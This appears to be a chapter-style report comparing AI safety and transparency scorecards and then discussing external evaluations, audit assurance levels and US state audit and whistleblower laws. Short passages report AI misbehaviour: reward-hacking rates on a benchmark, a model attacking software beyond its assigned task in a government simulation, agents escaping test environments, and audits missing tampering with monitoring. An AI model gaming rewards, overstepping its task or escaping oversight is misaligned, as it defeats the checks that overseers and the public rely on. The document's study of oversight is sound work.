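3. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, each expert covering only the domains they knew well. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.
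4. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

The "Current harms" domain combines scores on public benchmarks of safety with privacy, military use and the company's record of incidents. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. "Governance" includes legal structure and whistleblower protection. For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators, but its own reviewers did the scoring.

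The number of indicators in each domain is in brackets.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
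| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

These grades come from the table that the Future of Life Institute printed in both its full report and its summary. The text of the full report differs from the table in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+ overall and puts the best grade for existential safety at C-.

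Even the leaders got only a C+ for risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations.

### Recalculating the grades

Each letter stands for a number on the American university scale: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

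The difference comes from rounding. The institute calculates the overall score from exact domain scores but publishes only letter grades for the domains, and it appears to round these down. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is graded C, although it is only 0.02 short of a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 is graded C+, although it is closer to a B-. If Anthropic scored 2.95 in a domain, readers would see a B- and use 2.7 in their own calculation. The effect is largest at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers everything below 0.7. Mistral's domain grades average 0.12, but its overall score is 0.33, so reviewers must have given it some credit in domains where it got an F.

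Rounding also exaggerates small changes. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. By the summer its score had fallen by 0.03 points and its grade had dropped to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

Existential safety is the most disputed domain and has the lowest grades, so the table recalculates each company's score without it to show how much the result depends on it. For example, Anthropic's score of 2.66 means that its six domain scores add up to about 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so the other five add up to between 14.26 and 14.66, for an average of 2.85 to 2.93.

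| Company | Average of the six letters | Published score | Score without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.85–2.93 (B-) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | 2.40–2.48 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 (C) | 2.15–2.21 (C) |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 (D+) | 1.44–1.58 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 (D-) | 0.92–1.06 (D- or D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 (D-) | 0.90–1.04 (D- or D) |
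| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 (F) | 0.64–0.78 (F or D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 (F) | 0.42–0.56 (F) |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 (F) | 0.26–0.40 (F) |

If existential safety were left out of the grades, Anthropic would get a B-, so the headline that no company did better than a C+ depends on including it. The ranking would stay nearly the same, since only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, could change places.

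The order of the nine companies would also stay the same if all 37 indicators had equal weight. In the current scoring, each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers treated the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing. Weighting all 37 equally would raise Anthropic's letter average from 2.55 to 2.68.

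The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might base a grade for current harms mostly on benchmarks and another mostly on lawsuits over suicides. Military use was a new indicator in this edition, and reviewers applied it unevenly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all reversed earlier bans on military work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, which had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

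Readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Grades of B, B and F, for example, have the same average as three Cs. Publishing the range of grades for each domain would show where the reviewers disagreed without identifying them.

### One hundred questions about disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to judgement. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough about its flagship model. The indicators follow the supply chain:

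- 34 concern what goes into the model, such as the sources of the training data, the computing power and the water used in training.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards.
- 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its usage policy.

The researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports. Six didn't, including Anthropic and xAI, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. AI agents helped them search, and people reviewed every item. Companies could then clarify their practices. Klyman began working at Google in October 2025, but the team had finalised all scores by then, and he took no further part.

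When every indicator is worth the same number of points, topics with more indicators also count for more, even if nobody chose those weights. Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its training data, while five cover risks and another five cover safeguards built into the model. In principle, a company could say nothing about those risks and safeguards and still score 90.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and formed a top group with Writer and AI21 Labs, two other companies that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented these results as current in October 2026.

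Companies usually publish evaluations of their models, but Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores.

### Did transparency really fall?

The average was 58 in 2024, about 17 points higher. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The questions, the method of gathering evidence and the set of companies had all changed, but the headline of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a straightforward fall.

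The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025 the researchers merged some, split others and added new ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they also made several stricter. A company could previously earn separate points for defining its model's risks and for describing them, but one indicator now requires a specific list of the risks the company considered. A new indicator covers the overlap between training data and tests, and every company failed it. A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

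The sources of evidence also changed. In the 2024 edition, all 14 companies submitted their own reports, which could include information they had never published. Mistral didn't submit one in 2025, so the researchers had to look for its information themselves. The missing report may explain some of Mistral's fall, but it can't explain Meta's, because Meta did submit one.

Four of the 13 companies were new to the index (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba), and they were mostly secretive. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, and Meta scored 31, so DeepSeek and Alibaba must have averaged 29 or 30. Leaving out the four newcomers raises the 2025 average from about 41 to about 49, which removes about half of the apparent fall from the 2024 average of 58. The two years still aren't strictly comparable, because several companies from 2024 had left the index.

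Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and the indicators on computing stayed largely the same. This is better evidence of a decline than the average, because it compares one company's answers to largely the same questions. The index is much stronger evidence that companies disclosed little in 2025 than that they disclosed 17 points less than the year before.

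### The two results side by side

Eight companies appear in both indexes.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 | Change in transparency score since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Middle group | −5 |
| OpenAI | C | Middle group | −14 |
| Google (DeepMind) | C | Middle group | −6 |
| Meta | D+ | Middle group (31) | −29 |
| Alibaba | D- | Middle group | New |
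| xAI | F | Bottom group (14) | New |
| DeepSeek | F | Middle group | New |
| Mistral | F | Bottom group (18) | −37 |

Anthropic comes first among the eight in both, while xAI and Mistral do badly in both. The other companies are harder to place.

OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind on safety practices in the AI Safety Index but below Google in the transparency index. The AI Safety Index's reviewers liked the breadth of OpenAI's risk assessment and its use of outside testers, and criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear who could stop a release. Much of the transparency index covers other topics, such as training data and customers. The two results are compatible because a company can test its models widely and still refuse to disclose its training data.

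DeepSeek is a more extreme case. It scored about as well as Meta on transparency but got an F for safety, against Meta's D+. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, which earns points on the transparency index, as does describing how a model works. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index looked for a safety framework, dangerous-capability tests and a whistleblower policy, and found little or nothing. Publishing a model's design helps researchers but doesn't show that the company has checked whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

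Meta's results also seem to conflict, because its transparency score halved while it rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index. This is partly due to timing, since the two editions are seven months apart and Meta published a more detailed safety framework. The framework helped raise Meta's grade in that domain from D+ in winter to C- in summer. Meta also moved up partly because xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

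A customer choosing a supplier should therefore decide what they want to know before picking a scorecard. IBM's score of 95 would reassure someone worried about copyright in the training data. It is much less informative about catastrophic risk, and the AI Safety Index doesn't cover IBM.

### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

A company can improve its grade by writing a good whistleblower policy, even if it treats whistleblowers no better than before. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade companies on how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely reveal enough about it.

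The grades take some conduct into account. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. xAI's F for current harms partly reflects reports that people used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of models. It revealed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute advised it to test earlier. Companies that did not disclose their timing got no such advice, although some may have done the same.

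But reviewers can judge only the conduct they know about. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents had already been using the German wiki for three weeks by then, but nobody had reported it. The same reviewers, answering the same questions a few months later, could have given a different grade.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the scores as certificates of how safely a particular model works in practice. Direct tests are better for that purpose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one attempt, the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the startup Gray Swan, which runs models through 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing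 the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. On resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other text, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, came first. Attackers succeeded against it only 2.3% of the time.

Google's results show why a single grade for a company can mislead. A business that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to write code has good reason to worry about reward hacking, whatever Google DeepMind's overall grade is. But Gray Swan's tests don't cover who can stop a dangerous release or whether an employee can safely report one, so they can't replace the grades for governance.

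### Do the reviewers think too much alike?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and it chose the reviewers. One of them, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is distant, or that a ban would be harmful, would not count a company's decision not to endorse the call as a failure to share information.

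The calculation above partly answers this objection, since removing the whole existential safety domain leaves the ranking nearly the same. But a shared outlook could also influence the other domains. Safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, and half of the risk assessment indicators are about tests for dangerous capabilities.

The reviewers don't seem to agree on everything. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and overlook harms that have already killed people. Another argued that alignment is inadequate as a main safety strategy, because chatbots that flatter vulnerable users may be doing exactly what they were trained to do. When a company had no reported whistleblower cases, some reviewers saw nothing to assess, while others gave credit for the absence of retaliation.

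A panel that included people who doubt extreme risks would test the ranking better. If they also put Anthropic first and Mistral last, critics would find the ranking much harder to dismiss. If they ranked the companies differently, readers would learn which grades depend on a particular view of the future.

### Companies under different rules

The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, all got an F for risk assessment. But China's authorities don't publish the security assessments that companies have to file, so these companies may have done work that the reviewers never saw. American companies publish voluntary commitments more often than Chinese companies do.

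To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules. The guide distinguishes binding national laws from local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy speeches, and explains how they affect companies in practice. For example, a national standard for generative AI is formally voluntary, but companies use it to carry out the security assessments that the law requires. Companies that violate the binding rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can have their service suspended.

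The guide may have helped the Chinese companies. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Reviewers still criticized companies that relied entirely on the government, and one called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. The criticism is fair because Chinese rules don't currently require a plan for controlling highly advanced systems.

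Some indicators also fit Chinese companies poorly. Companies are scored on whether they have answered the G7's questionnaire, although its first round was not open to every country, and on whether they have signed the EU's code of practice. If a Chinese company currently gets nothing for either, and reviewers weight all ten indicators in the domain equally, full marks for both would add at most 4.3 × 2/10 × 1/6 = 0.14 points to its overall score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would move up from D- to D, while DeepSeek would still fail with 0.61.

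Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last even though it works under some of the world's strictest AI rules. Its score may be too low, because the EU code doesn't require signatories to publish their full safety frameworks, and Mistral could have one that the reviewers didn't see. The institute's survey gave Mistral a chance to describe such a framework, but it didn't reply. Z.ai, another non-American company, did reply.

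The grades don't support a simple ranking of countries. xAI, an American company, scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored only slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. One index includes one European company, and neither includes more than three Chinese companies, so a single firm can change a regional average considerably.

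Comparisons would be fairer if each indicator had three possible results: the company does this, the company doesn't, or outsiders can't tell. At present, the last two can easily get the same low grade. With three results, a confidential Chinese filing or a European framework would count as unknown until somebody with access confirmed its contents.

### Whether companies respond

The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure. The transparency index offers the clearest evidence that this can work. When its researchers asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 edition, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for answering.

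The effect on safety practices is less obvious. Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has barely moved in three editions, from 2.64 in summer 2025 to 2.67 in winter and 2.66 in summer 2026. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47. The company's practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened so much within a year, so some of these changes probably come from differences in the indicators, evidence and reviewers. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which a reviewer accused the company of undermining everyone's frameworks by weakening its promise to pause.

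Participation can also fall. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed that five leading companies had answered the winter survey, a first. xAI then skipped the summer survey.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ended up in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one, which may weaken the pressure from a ranking. A customer could change this by requiring a minimum grade in a particular domain before signing a contract, since a company would then lose money by staying in the middle.

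## Audits and other checks on whether reports are true

The people who compile scorecards mostly have to assume that companies' official statements are true. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, reports that it tested its filters before a release, that they stopped 99.9% of dangerous requests, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider with more access than the compilers could check whether Alder ran the test and whether the figure is right, and could judge whether it is acceptable for one dangerous request in a thousand to get through.

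An auditor could check Alder's records to see whether it ran the test, and repeat the test to check the figure. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable means deciding how much danger the public should bear, and better access can inform that decision but not settle it.

### Testing a model before its release

Outside evaluators mainly check a company's measurements, and what they find depends on how much they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They propose three levels:

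- AL1: "black-box" access, in which evaluators send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. This might suit a minor update.
- AL2: "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, with substantial information. This might suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3: "white-box" access to all of the model's internals, including the ability to train it further, with comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

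Where the EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation, it calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to these three standards, but the AI Office could interpret the code differently.

Limited access mostly leads evaluators to miss some of a model's abilities. For example, evaluators who saw only Astra's normal version would have missed nearly all of its ability to write exploits. Short deadlines have a similar effect, because evaluators can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days, but the British institute AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

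Outside tests can still change what a company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Outside tests can also cast doubt on a company's results. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked software outside its assigned task, which it had never done in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's result therefore did not hold in every setting, though it wasn't necessarily wrong.

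Even a good test covers only the model versions that evaluators receive. It can't show whether the company follows its safety framework, or whether its staff are already using a more dangerous model.

### Reviewing a company's risk report

A reviewer can also examine the reasoning in a company's risk report. This requires access to internal documents and to staff who will answer questions. METR had both when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage. The reviewer can then notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, or a test result that the company left out.

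A review's main weakness is that the company supplies the documents. If Alder's report omits an internal model, the reviewer may not know to ask about it. Documents can also repeat a measurement error, so a review works best alongside direct tests, such as METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

### Four levels of audit

An audit is broader and more systematic than a single test or review. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check both a company's claims and its practices, using confidential information, and that they look at the whole company. They give four reasons why an accurate finding about one system can be misleading:

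- The company may have other, riskier models.
- It may change the model's filters or tools after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- The public product may be secure while the model's weights are easy to steal.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit provides. Despite the similar name, they are separate from the access levels above. AL3 describes what evaluators receive to test a model, while AAL-3 describes a multi-year audit of a company.

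| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
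| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
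| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year with enough investment. The two higher levels were not yet feasible, and they suggested 2027 as the earliest date for both.

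For now, audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but probably not a company determined to deceive. An AAL-2 auditor could reproduce Alder's filter test and confirm that Alder ran it before the release, but might never learn that Alder had trained a second model without filters.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo, which might get more work if audits became standard. This is a reason to be cautious about how many audits they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their account of what audits miss, since that account makes audits look less useful.

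### Illinois' annual audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of this kind, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and model reports, and describe any material deviations.

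The audit therefore mainly checks whether a company did what it said. It could also check some measurements, because the rules ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Illinois General Assembly exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. If Alder reported its 99.9% figure honestly but made an understandable mistake in the test, the auditor could still find that it had complied.

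Companies with vague frameworks will also find it easier to pass an audit. If Alder promises to pause development when its filters fail, an auditor can check whether it paused. But if it promises only to consider a pause, the minutes of one meeting might be enough to show that it had complied.

Auditors will have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may protect its secrets by making auditors read the material on its premises and restricting their note-taking. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. DLA Piper points out that state officials have no explicit right to see the unredacted report, so they may be unable to tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

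The law requires audits only from companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of annual revenue. This weakens the objection from Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, who called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). A more serious problem is that the maximum fine for a first failure to get an audit is also $1 million, so a company might save money by skipping it, though later fines can be higher.

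### California's rules for auditors

California regulates who may carry out AI audits but does not require companies to have them. Under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, auditors must register with the state before they assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. They cannot evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

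The registration requirement starts in 2029, but Newsom ordered officials to open the register in 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under this law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a reason to get an audit, although they may prefer a lenient one. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they create separate Californian standards while national and international ones are still developing. OpenAI supported them.

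Newsom's order also asked for expert recommendations on stricter rules by 16 November. One proposal would place verification organisations inside frontier companies to audit them regularly. Another would require independent verification of the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that companies produce under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California currently accepts these documents without independent checks.

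### Voluntary promises

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match its offer of access similar to an employee's, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch a release decision as it happens instead of reconstructing it later from records. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may start to share their assumptions. The value of the pledges will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to examine and can publish criticism.

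On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that hired a weak auditor, or none, could be criticized but not fined.

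### Government requests and employees' disclosures

Governments with the legal authority to demand answers can question a company without being invited. The European Commission, for example, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about agents that escaped test environments. Officials need enough expertise to recognise a poor answer, and this kind of check can miss anything they don't think to ask about or the company hasn't noticed.

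Employees already have access and may know about problems that no outsider would think to ask about, but they need protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Similar protections start in Illinois in January 2027. DLA Piper says New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

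In Illinois, covered employees can report to state or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them.

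However, the Illinois General Assembly limited these protections to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in Alder's data centre who noticed an undisclosed training run might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law could still apply. An employee who found serious bias would also have trouble relying on the AI law, because bias is not a catastrophic risk. Even protected employees usually see only part of a company, so someone still has to investigate what they report.

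### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Financial auditors' independence has long been a problem, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them, and may drop an auditor who is too critical. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for favourable terms, and say that at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

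Illinois bans auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may go easy on it in the hope of being rehired the following year. The state could remove this incentive by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for the audits, as it will already charge them for the cost of running the law.

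AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply. The technology industry group TechNet objected that an Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

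TechNet's objection is weak when an auditor only has to check whether a company ran a promised test, but much stronger when the auditor has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A clean financial audit means that a company's accounts are reliable, not that its shares are a good investment. Similarly, an AI auditor can confirm that Alder's filters let through one dangerous request in a thousand, but legislators or regulators should decide whether that is too many.

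Companies also have good reasons to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with grey-box access could work out details of a model's size and design, and that someone who tests models for several companies could carry secrets between them. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Other industries reduce such risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that lets each side hide its information from the other during a test, but only on small models not in public use.

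These precautions justify company control over how auditors handle secrets, but not over what auditors conclude. SaferAI found no company that promised to leave evaluators' conclusions to them, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept limits on what they assessed. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors and withhold sensitive details from the public version, while the board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report.

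They also propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If Alder refused to release the logs of its filter test, the auditor would say publicly that it could not confirm the 99.9% figure.
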